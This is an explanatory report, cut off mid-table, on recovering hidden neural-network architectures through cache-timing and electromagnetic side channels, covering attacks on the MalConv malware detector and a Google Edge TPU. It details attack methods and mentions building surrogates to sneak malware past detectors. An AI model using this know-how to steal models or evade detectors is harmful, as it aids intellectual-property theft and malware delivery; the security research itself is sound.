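# Reverse-engineering closed neural-network applications through side channels

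## What a closed application hides and how its hardware can reveal it

A closed application is software or a device that people can use without receiving its source code, the design of its neural network or the numbers that network has learned. A typical example is an online malware detector, which runs a customer's uploaded program file through the company's network and returns a verdict of harmful or harmless. Another is a smart camera that recognises people on its own chip. Running a network takes time and memory, and the hardware draws current and emits electromagnetic radiation. All of these vary with the computation, and researchers have used that variation to work out parts of a network without access to its code.

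Malware detection is a convenient example because one detector, MalConv, is fully public. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*. MalConv is a neural network that takes in the raw bytes of an entire Windows program, a sequence that can run to more than two million steps. Work on this approach continues, and *Bytes to Threats* (2026) traces it from MalConv to transformers, the kind of network that language models use. A company selling a detector based on MalConv would want to keep four things secret.

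A closed neural-network application can hide four things: its pre-processing pipeline, architecture, weights and training data. The pre-processing pipeline turns raw input into what the network takes in. In MalConv, a malware detector described in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018), the software takes up to two megabytes of the file, pads shorter files with a special marker, cuts off longer ones, and turns each byte into an embedding, a short list of numbers that represents it. The architecture consists of the network's layers, their order, their connections and their settings. The weights are the numbers the network learns in training. For a malware detector, the training data is a large collection of files already labeled as harmful or harmless. The finished product does not contain this data, so a side channel mostly gives information about the other three.

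NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its guide to attacks on machine learning that cloud providers would typically like to keep both architecture and weights confidential. Weights are the obvious asset, since they come out of expensive training. But architectures cost money too. Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2020), in *How to Own NAS in Your Spare Time*, point out that MalConv's designers had to test a large number of failed designs before they found one that worked, and a recovered architecture would spare a competitor that search. (NAS is neural architecture search, the automated version of the same hunt.)

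### A network as a chain of matrix multiplications

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers from the layer before, computes weighted sums of them, and passes the sums through a simple fixed function. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) writes this as f(a) = g(Aa + B), where a is the incoming list, A holds the weights, B holds constants called biases, and g is the fixed function. g is often the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. MalConv has a short chain. Its embedding is followed by a convolutional layer, then a pooling layer that keeps only the largest values, and near the end a fully connected layer that produces the verdict.

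In a fully connected layer, every output is a weighted sum of every input, so a layer with 1,000 inputs and 100 outputs has 100,000 weights. A convolutional layer uses fewer weights because it has a set of small filters, each of which computes a weighted sum over a small window of the input, moves along by a fixed step called the stride, and repeats with the same weights. Filter size, number of filters and stride are examples of layer settings, the numbers that define one layer; many papers call them hyperparameters. MalConv has 128 filters, each 500 bytes wide, with a stride of 500, so the windows do not overlap and a full two-megabyte file contains roughly 4,000 of them.

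Fully connected and convolutional layers can both be computed by matrix multiplication. In a fully connected layer, the inputs form one matrix and the weights another. A convolutional layer's data must first be rearranged, and Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2018) describe the steps in *Cache Telepathy*. For example, a layer might apply ten filters of 3 by 3 pixels to a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, moving each filter one pixel at a time. Each filter fits in 30 × 30 = 900 positions and covers 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 numbers at each position. The software turns each window into a column, giving a matrix of 27 rows and 900 columns, and each filter into a row, giving a matrix of 10 rows and 27 columns. Multiplying the two matrices computes the whole layer at once.

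Multiplying a matrix of M rows and K columns by one of K rows and N columns takes M × N × K multiplications, each with an addition, according to NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*. The layer above therefore needs 10 × 900 × 27 = 243,000 multiplications. Enlarging the filters to 5 by 5 reduces the number of positions to 784, but each covers 75 numbers, so the total more than doubles to 588,000. According to Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, matrix multiplication largely determines what the hardware gives off because it accounts for most of a network's arithmetic and running time.

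### Coarse leaks and faint ones

A side channel is an unintended signal from a running computation. NIST's glossary entry for *side channel* covers running time, memory use, power consumption and electromagnetic emission. A trace is one recording of such a signal while the network runs, for example a list of times when certain functions started or a curve of power against time.

The architecture shows up in a trace because it fixes which operations run, in what order and for how long. In the systems that Hong and colleagues studied, running time was proportional to the number of multiplications and the sequence of operations did not depend on the input, so one trace of a full run was enough. *SoK* (systematization of knowledge), a 2024 survey of physical attacks on neural networks by Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, reports that different types of layer draw power in recognisably different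 patterns. On a simple processor, one can sometimes count the layers by looking at the power trace.

This information is coarse and can be ambiguous. A filter of 3 by 4 and one of 4 by 3 need the same number of multiplications on a square image, so the amount of work cannot separate them. Horváth and colleagues ran both on a commercial accelerator (a chip built for running networks) and found that the electromagnetic traces still differed enough to distinguish the two. Graphics processors and similar chips carry out many operations at once, which blurs the boundaries between layers, and simple counting often fails. Potluri and Koushanfar's *SoK*, a separate survey of hardware attacks and defences, classifies 64 percent of the work as concerning chips that execute serially, which are the easier case, although accelerators that work in parallel dominate real products.

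Weights are harder to recover. Multiplying by 0.31 usually takes just as long as multiplying by 0.32 and uses the same sequence of operations. The weight's value does affect which bits flip inside the chip, but this changes the power it draws only very slightly, so an attacker has to collect many traces and look for the effect statistically. Qaiss and colleagues simulated an ideal attacker with no measurement noise, who needed fewer than ten traces to recover the key of AES, a standard cipher, but could need more than 150,000 for even simple networks. There is also far more to recover, since the AES key in that comparison has sixteen bytes, whereas a network may have millions or billions of weights, as Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025) observe in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*.

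The distinction between coarse and faint is not always clear, because some accelerators skip work when a value is zero, which makes their visible activity depend on the values. *I Know What You See* (2018) describes an earlier attack by Hua and colleagues that used this shortcut to recover weights from the pattern of memory accesses.

Side-channel analysis began in the 1990s as a way to recover cryptographic keys from smart cards and other small devices. From about 2018, researchers applied it to neural networks. *I Know What You See* reconstructed input images from an accelerator's power draw, Yan and colleagues inferred architectures through a shared cache, and *CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018) recovered both the layers and the weights of simple networks.

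### Three kinds of access

The signals an attacker can record depend on the attacker's access to the machine. Cloud companies rent parts of one computer to many customers, and a co-tenant is another customer on the same physical machine as the victim. Software separates their programs, but the programs may share the processor's cache, a small store of fast memory. A co-tenant can watch how this cache behaves without touching the hardware. Hong et al. and Yan et al. both assume that the attacker can get a program onto the victim's machine, which earlier cloud experiments suggest is feasible. They also assume that the victim runs software the attacker can study in advance, which is a mild assumption because the common frameworks for running neural networks are open source.

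A person who holds the device is in a stronger position. Companies put networks on cameras, drones and cars to reduce delay and to avoid sending private data to the cloud. No interface on the device exposes the weights, but a buyer can measure its power or emissions in a laboratory. The attacker doesn't have to own the device. Horváth and colleagues give the example of a hospital employee who fixes a probe to a portable ultrasound machine, and they also count cloud operators as possible attackers. They make the generous assumptions that their standard attacker has an identical device to practise on and faces no countermeasures.

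A customer who can only send queries is in the weakest position to learn about a closed application. NIST's *query access* entry defines this level of access as the ability to put queries to a trained model and obtain its predictions or generations. The replies are the product's intended output, so a query is not itself a side channel. Queries are the benchmark for side-channel measurements, which add little if a customer could learn the same thing by asking. More detailed replies reveal more, so a customer learns more from a detector that returns "harmful, 93 percent" than from one that returns only "harmful". Queries may also cost money, and sending many may attract notice.

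An attacker can hold more than one of these positions. The camera's owner can show it chosen pictures while recording its emissions, and a co-tenant can subscribe to the service that shares its hardware.

### Four goals, and two ways to judge a copy

Fingerprinting identifies which known model is running. The attacker records a trace of each candidate model and picks the one that best matches the target's trace, so the method can only identify models among the candidates. Fingerprinting is often all an attacker needs, because many products adapt a public model. Adnan Siraj Rakin, writing for Computer Architecture Today, argues that for most practical applications, recovering the architecture now amounts to detecting which existing one is in use.

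Reconstructing an unknown architecture is harder, since the attacker has to establish the layers, connections and settings piece by piece. Guessing is hopeless because a single family of image-recognition networks has more than 10<sup>35</sup> possible designs, by Yan and colleagues' count. Many attacks assume the family in advance, which makes the task easier but limits them to variants of a familiar design. Papers use "architecture extraction" for both fingerprinting and reconstruction, so it helps to check what the attacker knew at the start. This report uses "architecture inference" as the umbrella term for working out a hidden network's architecture from anything observable.

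Weight extraction is the recovery of the learned weights, exactly or approximately. Every method that Horváth and colleagues surveyed requires knowing the architecture first. Exact recovery is impossible from replies alone, even in principle, because different weights can produce identical behaviour. Jagielski and colleagues give the example of doubling the weights and bias going into one ReLU unit and halving the weights coming out, which leaves every reply unchanged. Queries can at most recover a functionally equivalent network, which gives the same output as the original on every possible input. A physical measurement can avoid this limit, at least in principle, because it picks up the numbers the chip actually uses.

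An attacker can avoid all of this by building a surrogate, a model trained or rebuilt to stand in for the hidden one. Usually, the attacker submits many unlabelled files, collects the application's verdict on each, and trains a new network on these pairs. The new network does not need to share any layers with the original.

How good such a copy is depends on its purpose, and Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two measures. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the copy gives the correct answer, while fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the original, errors included. Suppose the commercial detector judges 90 of 100 test files correctly. A copy that repeats all 100 of its verdicts has 90 percent accuracy and 100 percent fidelity. If the copy instead judged every file correctly, its accuracy would be 100 percent but its fidelity only 90 percent, because it would disagree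 with the original on the ten files the original got wrong. Both figures depend on which files are tested, and only a functionally equivalent copy is guaranteed to agree with the original on every input.

A rival who wants a free malware detector would take the more accurate copy. Someone who wants to get a malicious program past the original would prefer the more faithful copy, because it is likely to miss the same malware. *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) calls these motives theft and reconnaissance.

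Training a copy on an application's replies is more useful for theft than for reconnaissance. To test the method's limits, Jagielski and Papernot assumed an attacker who knew the architecture, the training procedure and the exact training data. They ran the original training twice and compared the results. The two networks were not functionally equivalent, because training starts from random weights, takes the data in random order and runs on graphics processors whose arithmetic is not perfectly repeatable. So even an attacker with all this knowledge could not reproduce the network's function exactly by retraining, and would have to recover the weights directly.

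## A malware detector rebuilt through a shared processor cache

A co-tenant who watches a processor's cache can sometimes work out a neural network's whole architecture, though not its weights. In 2020, Hong and colleagues correctly recovered every layer and layer setting of the malware detector MalConv from a single trace. This built on work from 2018, in which several of the same researchers showed that the cache reveals the order of a network's layers, and Yan and colleagues showed that it reveals the sizes of the matrices inside them.

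### Two ways to read a shared cache

A processor keeps recently used instructions and data in its caches because main memory is slow. Each core has its own caches, and all the cores usually share a larger one, the last-level cache. Two customers' programs can run on different cores, with separate memory, and still compete for space in the shared cache. Neither program can read what the other has stored, but each can time its own reads to tell whether the data it read was in the cache.

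Flush+Reload, which Yuval Yarom and Katrina Falkner described in 2014, relies on code that the attacker's program shares with the victim's. Most neural-network applications take their functions from a framework, a library of ready-made code such as TensorFlow or PyTorch, and an operating system normally keeps one copy of a library in memory for all its programs. The attacker chooses a piece of that library, such as the start of the function that computes a convolutional layer, flushes it from the cache, waits briefly, and reads it again. A fast read means another program has called the function and brought it back into the cache, while a slow read means the code came from main memory because no program had used it since the flush. By repeating this for several functions, the attacker can list which ones ran and when.

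Prime+Probe works without any shared code. A cache consists of many small sets, and each memory address can go into only one of them. The attacker fills a set with data (priming), waits, and then reads the data again (probing). If the victim has meanwhile used memory that belongs in that set, it has pushed out some of the attacker's data, and the probe takes longer.

Prime+Probe gives a less specific signal, because any program that uses any address belonging to the set causes the same delay. The cache also does not always evict the entry the attacker expects, so filling the set once may leave the victim's code in place. When Yan and colleagues compared the two methods on the same computation, the noise with Flush+Reload was sparse and easy to filter out, while with Prime+Probe it ran through many consecutive measurements. Matrix multiplication calls the same few functions in a regular rhythm,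 so they removed most of the Prime+Probe noise by keeping only bursts of activity that were long enough and evenly spaced.

Both methods require the attacker's program to run on the same physical processor as the victim's and to share a cache with it. Flush+Reload also requires both programs to use the same physical copy of the library in memory, as programs under one operating system normally do. But cloud customers usually rent virtual machines, which are simulated computers that each have their own operating system and their own copy of every library. Two virtual machines share a library only if the cloud provider merges identical pieces of memory to save space, a technique called page de-duplication.

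### Function calls give the order of the layers

TensorFlow has a separate function for each type of operation, which runs once each time the operation occurs in the network. In *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Operating in the Presence of Cache*, Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2018) used Flush+Reload to count these calls and record their order, an attack they named DeepRecon. It yields eight counts, including the numbers of convolutional layers, fully connected layers, pooling layers, ReLUs, and additions that merge two branches of a network.

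They tested it on 13 public image-recognition networks. VGG19, a plain chain of layers, contains 62 operations of the types they counted, and their counts were off by one to three in total. For ResNet50, which has 173 such operations and many branches, the counts were off by two to three in total. The errors fell in different places on each of ten runs, and the researchers found no pattern an attacker could use to filter them out. Some errors occurred because other programs disturbed the cache, and others because the victim called a function just as the attacker was checking it.

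A few wrong entries do little harm if the attacker knows roughly what to expect. ResNets consist of two kinds of block, one with four convolutional layers and the other with three, so counting the layers in a block is enough to identify it. For fingerprinting, Hong and colleagues did not need the order of the entries. They recorded each of the 13 networks 50 times and trained decision trees, which classify data through a series of yes-or-no questions, on the eight counts. The 100 percent accuracy they report is for the best of the trees they trained on different parts of the data, and the average was 90 percent.

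Hong and colleagues' motivating example was also a malware detector, in this case antivirus software on the victim's computer. To find out what such software misses, an attacker would normally have to put many test files on the machine, and the victim might notice. Instead, the attacker gets the victim to install a browser extension that watches the cache to recover the detector's architecture. The attacker then trains a surrogate with that architecture on public malware samples and tests malicious files against it. The researchers offered this as an illustration and did not carry it out.

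DeepRecon recovers neither layer settings nor weights. Two networks with the same sequence of layers but different filter sizes look identical to it, since they call the same functions in the same order. To test whether weights could leak, the researchers changed the inputs and weights and recorded which lines of the framework's code ran. The matrix multiplication ran the same way regardless of the values. Watching which instructions a program fetches therefore does not reveal the values it multiplies, and the researchers suspect that this limits every cache attack on neural networks that targets instructions.

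### Matrix sizes give the layer settings

To find the settings, Yan and colleagues looked inside the matrix multiplications. Their attack, Cache Telepathy, works because a layer's settings determine the sizes of its matrices, and an attacker can mostly work backwards from those sizes to the settings.

The convolutional layer here takes an input W pixels wide and H pixels high, with D channels, and applies D′ filters of R by R pixels with a stride of 1. The software first pads the input with a border of zeros, which increases the width and height by P pixels each. The example in the last column has 64 input channels, 128 filters of 3 by 3 pixels, an input of 56 by 56 pixels and P = 2.

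| Matrix | Rows | Columns | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | D′ | D × R² | 128 × 576 |
| Rearranged input | D × R² | (W − R + P + 1) × (H − R + P + 1) | 576 × 3,136 |
| Output | D′ | (W − R + P + 1) × (H − R + P + 1) | 128 × 3,136 |

The 576 is 64 × 9, because a 3 by 3 filter covers nine numbers in each of the 64 channels. The 3,136 is 56 × 56, the number of positions at which a filter three pixels wide fits into the padded input of 58 by 58. (Yan and colleagues print the column formula without the + 1, in both the 2018 preprint and the 2020 conference paper. That would give this layer 55 × 55 = 3,025 columns, which is wrong.)

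Suppose an observer knows only the matrix sizes. The filter matrix has 128 rows, so the layer has 128 filters. It has 576 columns, and the previous layer's output matrix had 64 rows, one for each channel. If the filters are square, as in nearly all modern convolutional networks, their width is √(576/64) = 3. The previous and new output matrices both have 3,136 columns, so the layer kept the picture at 56 by 56. With 3 by 3 filters and a stride of 1, that requires a total padding of 2.

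If the next layer's input had only 784 columns, the picture would have shrunk by a factor of √(3,136/784) = 2 in each direction. Either a pooling layer or a stride of 2 could cause this. Both have the same effect on the matrix sizes, so Yan and colleagues had to keep both possibilities.

Fully connected layers are simpler. Each needs one matrix multiplication, so the number of multiplications gives the number of layers, and the dimensions of each weight matrix give the number of units in that layer.

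An attacker can infer matrix sizes from cache activity because fast multiplication libraries cut large matrices into blocks that fit into the cache, and call the same few functions for every block. The block size is public in an open-source library, so counting the calls gives the approximate size of the matrix. Timing the last, smaller blocks gives the rest. OpenBLAS, a widely used open-source library, divides what remains after the full-size blocks equally between the last two. With blocks of 100 rows, for instance, an attacker might count six blocks and find that the last two each take three-quarters of the usual time. The matrix then has 4 × 100 + 2 × 75 = 550 rows.

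This can fail for small matrices, because a dimension no larger than two blocks may have no full-sized block to compare with. The attacker then learns only a range, as happened in many layers of ResNet-50. But the settings must be whole numbers, which often leaves only one possible value in the range. For one layer, the trace put the number of input rows between 68 and 384, and the attacker measured 118 rows in the previous layer's output. The ratio of input rows to those output rows must be the square of a whole number. Since 118 × 4 is 472, which is above the range, the filter can only be 1 by 1.

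Networks such as ResNet also have shortcuts, connections that carry an earlier layer's output past several layers and add it to a later layer's output. The addition takes time, so an unusually long pause between two matrix multiplications suggests that a shortcut ends there. The shortcut must start at a layer whose output has the same dimensions, because matrices can only be added if they are the same size. In the last two of ResNet-50's four groups of layers, the matrices were too small for the pauses to be informative.

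Yan and colleagues measured success by how many architectures remained possible after the attack. They tested two multiplication libraries, OpenBLAS and Intel's MKL. MKL's source code is not public, so they first had to find its block sizes by experiment.

| | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | more than 5.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> | more than 6 × 10<sup>46</sup> |
| OpenBLAS, either method | 16 | 512 |
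| MKL, Flush+Reload | 64 | 6,144 |
| MKL, Prime+Probe | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> |

The first row depends heavily on what one counts. Yan and colleagues allow 32 possible numbers of filters and 11 filter sizes, which makes 352 options for each convolutional layer. VGG-16 repeats five distinct layers, so they count 352<sup>5</sup>, or about 5.4 × 10<sup>12</sup>, possible networks. In the 2018 preprint, they counted all sixteen layers separately and got more than 10<sup>35</sup>. The attack left 16 candidates in both versions. I would therefore pay more attention to the number of candidates left than to the size of the reduction, because an attacker would have to train and compare all of them. Yan and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $2,000 for 16 candidates and $74,000 for 512, based on two days on a graphics processor for each network and the cloud prices of the time.

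One entry in the table is hopeless because MKL multiplies small matrices without the usual blocks, and Prime+Probe was too noisy to detect the remaining signal.

### Twenty candidates for MalConv

Hong and colleagues objected that earlier cache attacks worked only if the attacker knew the target's architecture family, such as VGG or ResNet. A company with a valuable architecture has presumably not used a standard one. In *How to Own NAS in Your Spare Time*, they combined the order of function calls with the time each operation took to try to reconstruct designs outside the familiar families.

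The researchers simulated a cloud server on which the attacker and the victim each have a virtual machine. The attacker needs to be on that server only while recording the trace. The attacker can study the framework's public code elsewhere beforehand, then clean up the trace and search for an architecture that fits it elsewhere afterwards. The researchers' cleanup included merging entries that were close together in time, because a slow function can show up several times in the raw trace.

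MalConv is harder to reverse-engineer than a simple chain of layers because its convolutional stage has two branches. Its embedding turns each byte into eight numbers, which the network splits into two groups of four. Each group passes through its own convolutional layer. The network then maps one layer's output to values between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the other's, so one branch controls how much of the other gets through. Pooling and the fully connected layers follow.

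The trace shows all of this as a single list because the processor carries out the operations one after another. The multiplication needs two inputs, so the attacker can tell that two branches meet there. But the list does not show where the branches split or which earlier operations belong to each.

Hong and colleagues therefore generated every arrangement compatible with the list. Their algorithm starts at the last operation and works backwards. It connects an operation with one input to the operation before it. When an operation has two inputs, the algorithm tries the different ways of dividing the earlier operations into two branches, and continues backwards along each. For MalConv, this produced 20 candidate graphs.

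They then used timing to eliminate candidates. They had already measured how long convolutional and fully connected layers take with many different settings and put the results in a lookup table, so they could match each duration in the trace to a small group of possible settings. For every graph, they checked whether any combination of these settings would turn an input of two million bytes, each represented by eight numbers, into a single verdict.

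Most wrong graphs fail this test because their dimensions are incompatible. For instance, if one branch had no convolutional layer, it would output two million positions. The other would output only 4,000, since MalConv's filters move 500 bytes at a time, so the two could not be multiplied element by element. Only one candidate passed, and its graph and settings matched MalConv exactly.

The lookup table matters more than the general rule that running time is proportional to the number of multiplications, because that rule holds only between layers of the same kind. In Hong and colleagues' toy example, an ordinary convolutional layer took 2 million processor cycles, while a depthwise layer took almost 3.7 million despite needing far fewer multiplications. A depthwise layer applies a separate filter to each channel, whereas an ordinary filter covers all the channels at once. The depthwise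 layer was probably slower because it processes each channel as a separate small job. An attacker therefore has to measure each kind of layer separately.

### 180,224 candidates for ProxylessNAS-CPU

The second target was ProxylessNAS-CPU, an image-recognition network that other researchers had found by automated search and optimised for speed on ordinary processors. It is much deeper than MalConv and has many branches, so listing every possible graph operation by operation would have been infeasible.

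Automated searches usually build a network by repeating a few types of block. Hong and colleagues looked for these blocks in the trace by counting how often each sequence of up to nine operations occurred. They discarded sequences that broke the known rules of such searches, such as the rule that a normalisation step follows each convolution, and kept the most frequent remaining sequence of each length. The longest block they found had nine operations and occurred eight times. Building the graphs from blocks instead of single operations reduced the number of candidates to 180,224.

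Rules about the layers then determined most of the settings. A depthwise layer has as many outputs as inputs, and it starts about one matrix multiplication for each channel. The trace showed 143 multiplications in one such layer. Channel numbers are almost always even, so the true number was probably 142 or 144, and it was 144. The layer after a depthwise one always has 1 by 1 filters with a stride of 1. One of the remaining ordinary convolutional layers still had about 60 combinations of settings to measure and compare. Again one candidate remained, with no errors.

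The reconstruction took 12 hours on ordinary processors. Hong and colleagues compare this with 40,000 hours on graphics processors to find such a network by search, which overstates the saving because the 40,000 hours were spent finding NASNet, a different network. The ProxylessNAS paper reports 200 hours for its own search. Hong and colleagues justify the larger figure in a note, saying that the 200 hours exclude the time needed to find the design from which the search started, and they name NASNet as an example of such a design. But elsewhere in their paper they say that this search started from MobileNetV2. Twelve hours against 200 is still a large saving, particularly as ordinary processors are cheaper, but it is a factor of about 17 rather than more than 3,000.

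### How much an exact match proves

Both targets were published designs standing in for secret ones. The researchers needed known designs to check their answer, which is a reasonable way to test a method, but it meant they knew the right answer while choosing which settings to consider. For MalConv's convolutional layers, the lookup table covered ten filter widths between 1 and 10,000, nine strides and eight channel counts. MalConv's actual width and stride, both 500, and its channel count of 128 were all in the table. If its designers had chosen a width of 480, the table would have had no entry for it, and the attacker would have found no match or a wrong one.

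A real attacker could make the table finer, but would then need more measurements and would probably be left with more candidates. Two successful cases are too few to estimate how many more. I think the result is good evidence that a trace contains enough information to identify a design like MalConv, and weaker evidence that an attacker who had never seen the design could narrow the candidates to exactly one.

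For ProxylessNAS-CPU, the attacker also knows the search space, the set of designs from which the automated search could choose. Hong and colleagues say their attacker does not know the starting design, MobileNetV2, but they also say that this search space sets the number of layers and filters in each block relative to the corresponding block of MobileNetV2. Their algorithm uses only part of this knowledge, mainly the layer types and the rules for combining them. Still, the abstract's phrase "without knowing the architecture family" seems to me fair for the MalConv result but a stretch for this one. An attacker facing a company's private search space would first have to guess its rules.

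Hong and colleagues count the embedding, both convolutional layers, the multiplication and the pooling as part of MalConv's pre-processing pipeline, so most of what they reconstructed under that name is network architecture. They did not reconstruct everything that happens before the embedding. For example, they took the input length as given when they tested which candidates fitted.

The reconstruction recovered no weights, so an attacker who completes it has an untrained MalConv and still needs a large collection of labelled files to train it on. The resulting detector would share the original's design, but its errors would differ.

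The attacker also has to use the same version of the same framework as the victim, because the functions to watch and the time they take differ between versions. Hong and colleagues consider this realistic, since cloud providers recommend a few common frameworks to their customers and run standardised hardware on which an attacker can prepare the lookup table. They showed on a small network that both PyTorch and TensorFlow leak in this way. They also proposed ways for a framework to disguise its computations, such as adding decoy operations, but all of them require extra computation or memory.

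### Reconstruction without a shared library

The shared copy of the library looks like the easiest condition to take away from the attacker, since a provider can stop merging memory between customers. Prime+Probe does not need a shared copy, but the attackers discussed so far still had to study the library's code to know what to look for.

Yuntao Liu and Ankur Srivastava removed both requirements in 2020 with an attack called GANRED. According to the University of Maryland's *Work by Srivastava, Liu wins Best Paper Award at the 2020 ACM*, it needs neither shared memory nor access to the library's code. The attacker uses Prime+Probe to record the victim's overall cache use, then builds another network and records its cache use too. Where the recordings differ, the attacker changes the new network, repeating this until they match. The name comes from generative adversarial networks, in which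 one network produces imitations and another tries to tell them from the real thing. GANRED replaces the network that judges the imitations with a simple measure of the difference between the two recordings.

GANRED yields a single architecture, whereas Cache Telepathy yields a list. Liu and Srivastava, at the University of Maryland, report that the effort grows only in proportion to the number of layers. They recovered the exact structure of AlexNet and three versions of VGG, all well-known networks whose layers form a simple chain. Matching a chain layer by layer is much easier than reconstructing the branches of MalConv or ProxylessNAS-CPU. GANRED therefore shows that some architectures can be recovered without the shared library, but not that this is possible for the kind of design that Hong and colleagues reconstructed.

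Instead of using a framework at run time, some companies use a compiler to turn the finished network into a stand-alone program (an executable) with its own optimised code. Chen (2024), in slides for the Black Hat Europe security conference, argues that none of the earlier cache attacks work on such programs, because they have no shared memory and no common library to study in advance. Liu and colleagues (2024), in *DeepCache*, nevertheless attacked these executables through the cache, again with Prime+Probe. The compiler arranges a network's memory accesses to use the cache as efficiently as possible, and these arrangements leave their own patterns.

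### Whether clouds meet the conditions

The main results all came from the researchers' own machines, not a commercial cloud. Yan and colleagues ran the attacker and the victim as two programs under the same operating system on one workstation, and Hong and colleagues used a similar setup in 2018. In their 2020 attack, Hong and colleagues used virtual machines, which is closer to how a commercial cloud works.

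An attacker can probably still get onto the victim's server, at least sometimes. The experiments that Hong and colleagues cite for this date from 2015 or earlier, and providers may have changed how they place customers since then. But cloud companies keep their prices down by sharing machines between customers. Yan and colleagues add that machine-learning services let customers upload their own code, so a provider cannot easily tell an attacker's program from an ordinary job.

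Shared memory is the weaker point. In the 2018 preprint, Yan and colleagues wrote that page de-duplication was widely deployed in public clouds. In the 2020 version, they wrote instead that most providers disable it for security reasons. If so, the attack on MalConv would fail between two virtual machines in most clouds, because Flush+Reload requires shared memory. It could still work between programs that run under one operating system and use the same copy of the framework. Providers may have changed their settings since 2020, though, so the paper's remark is weak evidence about clouds in 2026.

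The cache attacks target the main processor, but many networks now run on graphics processors. Hong and colleagues argue that this makes little difference, because the framework calls the same functions on the main processor before handing the calculation over. They say an attacker would still see the order of the operations and would only need a new table of timings. I find the claim about the order convincing, but I doubt the one about timings, because frameworks normally hand a job to the graphics processor and carry on without waiting for it to finish. The time between two calls may then be a poor measure of how long the calculation took. Without good timings, an attacker would get roughly what DeepRecon provides, a list of layers without their settings.

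## Layer settings read from a commercial edge chip

When a network runs on its own device, there are no co-tenants to watch its cache, but anyone holding the device can put a probe over the chip and record its electromagnetic emissions. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) did this with a Google Edge TPU, a commercial accelerator, and recovered nearly all the layer settings of 18 networks, but no weights. Their attack identifies one layer at a time by running possible layers on the same kind of chip and comparing the traces, so the attacker does not need to have seen the network's design before.

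### The chip and what the attacker needs

The Edge TPU (tensor processing unit) is a small, low-power chip that Google designed to run neural networks quickly. According to Google's *Coral technology*, it performs 4 trillion operations a second and uses half a watt for each trillion. Google has sold it under the Coral brand on development boards and USB sticks. According to Google's *Coral moves out of beta*, the company has also sold it on modules and cards that other manufacturers can build into their products. The Pixel 4 phone contains a version of the design, according to Howard and Gupta's (2019) *Introducing the Next Generation of On-Device Vision Models*.

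Google keeps the chip's internal layout and instruction set secret. The emissions were strongest at 500 million cycles per second, which suggested that this was the clock speed. That speed fits the advertised performance. If the chip has a grid of 64 by 64 multipliers, as earlier work assumed, and each does one multiplication and one addition per cycle, the chip performs 4.1 trillion operations a second.

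Kurian and colleagues measured a Coral development board. Their attacker has the device running the hidden network and can give the network random inputs of known dimensions, but does not need to see its outputs. The attacker must also be able to run other networks on the chip and know which software prepares networks for it. For an Edge TPU, this is TensorFlow Lite, Google's framework for small devices. The attacker does not need to know the hidden network's family or training data.

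### A classifier for fifteen known designs

Fingerprinting is easier than reconstruction on a chip like this, as it was with the cache. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) tested fingerprinting on an NVIDIA Jetson Nano, a small computer with its own graphics processor. They made eight versions of each of 15 public image-recognition architectures, with different random weights. They trained and tuned a small neural-network classifier on 15,000 traces from five of the versions, then tested it on 900 traces from the other three. It identified the architecture correctly 99 percent of the time.

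The researchers could also tell the architectures apart by eye. The three DenseNets in the set produced similar patterns but ran for different lengths of time. NASNetMobile took about as long as EfficientNet-B4, but its signal kept dropping almost to zero. Changing the weights made little difference to the overall trace, so an attacker can imitate a layer's emissions without knowing its weights.

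Like any fingerprinting attack, this one fails if the device runs an architecture the classifier was not trained on, as Horváth and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker could train it on more public architectures, but these would not include a company's private design.

### Recovering one layer at a time

An attacker might instead train a classifier to recognise individual layers, so that it would work on any combination of them. But a layer's emissions also depend on the layers before it. Kurian and colleagues illustrate this with two small networks, each with a convolutional layer followed by a pooling layer. The pooling layers have identical settings, but the convolutional layer has 8 filters in one network and 32 in the other. The second network's pooling layer therefore has four times as many channels to process, and the two traces look very different. A classifier trained in advance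 would need examples of every layer after every possible sequence of earlier layers.

If a network has 30 layers and each layer has 200 options, there are 200<sup>30</sup>, or about 10<sup>69</sup>, possible networks, far too many to record. But if an attacker identifies the layers in order, building on those already known, each layer requires only 200 comparisons, for a total of 6,000.

The attack begins with one trace of the hidden network. The attacker builds a one-layer network for each option, runs it on the chip and records its emissions as a template. Software then slides each template along the first part of the hidden network's trace and calculates Pearson's correlation coefficient at every position. The coefficient is 1 if the two curves rise and fall in exact proportion and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The template with the highest correlation gives the settings of the first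 layer, and the position of the match shows where that layer begins.

In the next round, the attacker builds two-layer networks that all start with the layer found in the first round and differ only in the second layer. The second layer therefore receives an input of the same dimensions as in the hidden network. The attacker again keeps the best match, and continues until the layers account for the whole trace. For MobileNet V1, one of the networks tested, the attack correctly identified the first layer as a convolutional layer with eight 3 by 3 filters and a stride of 2. In the second round, it identified a depthwise layer with 3 by 3 filters and a stride of 1.

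Kurian and colleagues call this online template building because the attacker makes the templates during the attack, after identifying the earlier layers. Horváth and colleagues had suggested much the same approach for the Jetson Nano. They tried it on a network of three fully connected layers, removing one layer or ReLU at a time to see which part of the trace disappeared.

Kurian and colleagues describe TPUXtract as the "first comprehensive attack that can extract previously unseen models". The claim to be first depends on the word "comprehensive", because Hong and colleagues had reconstructed MalConv through the cache in 2020 without a list of known models. TPUXtract covers more types of layer and settings, and it works on a commercial accelerator whose inner workings are secret.

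### 5,528 options and three hours per layer

Kurian and colleagues list the following options for each layer. The activation function is the layer's fixed function, such as ReLU.

| Layer type | Settings that vary | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 9 filter counts × 6 filter sizes × 2 strides × 2 kinds of padding × 2 activation functions | 432 |
| Depthwise | 6 filter sizes × 2 strides × 2 kinds of padding × 2 activation functions | 48 |
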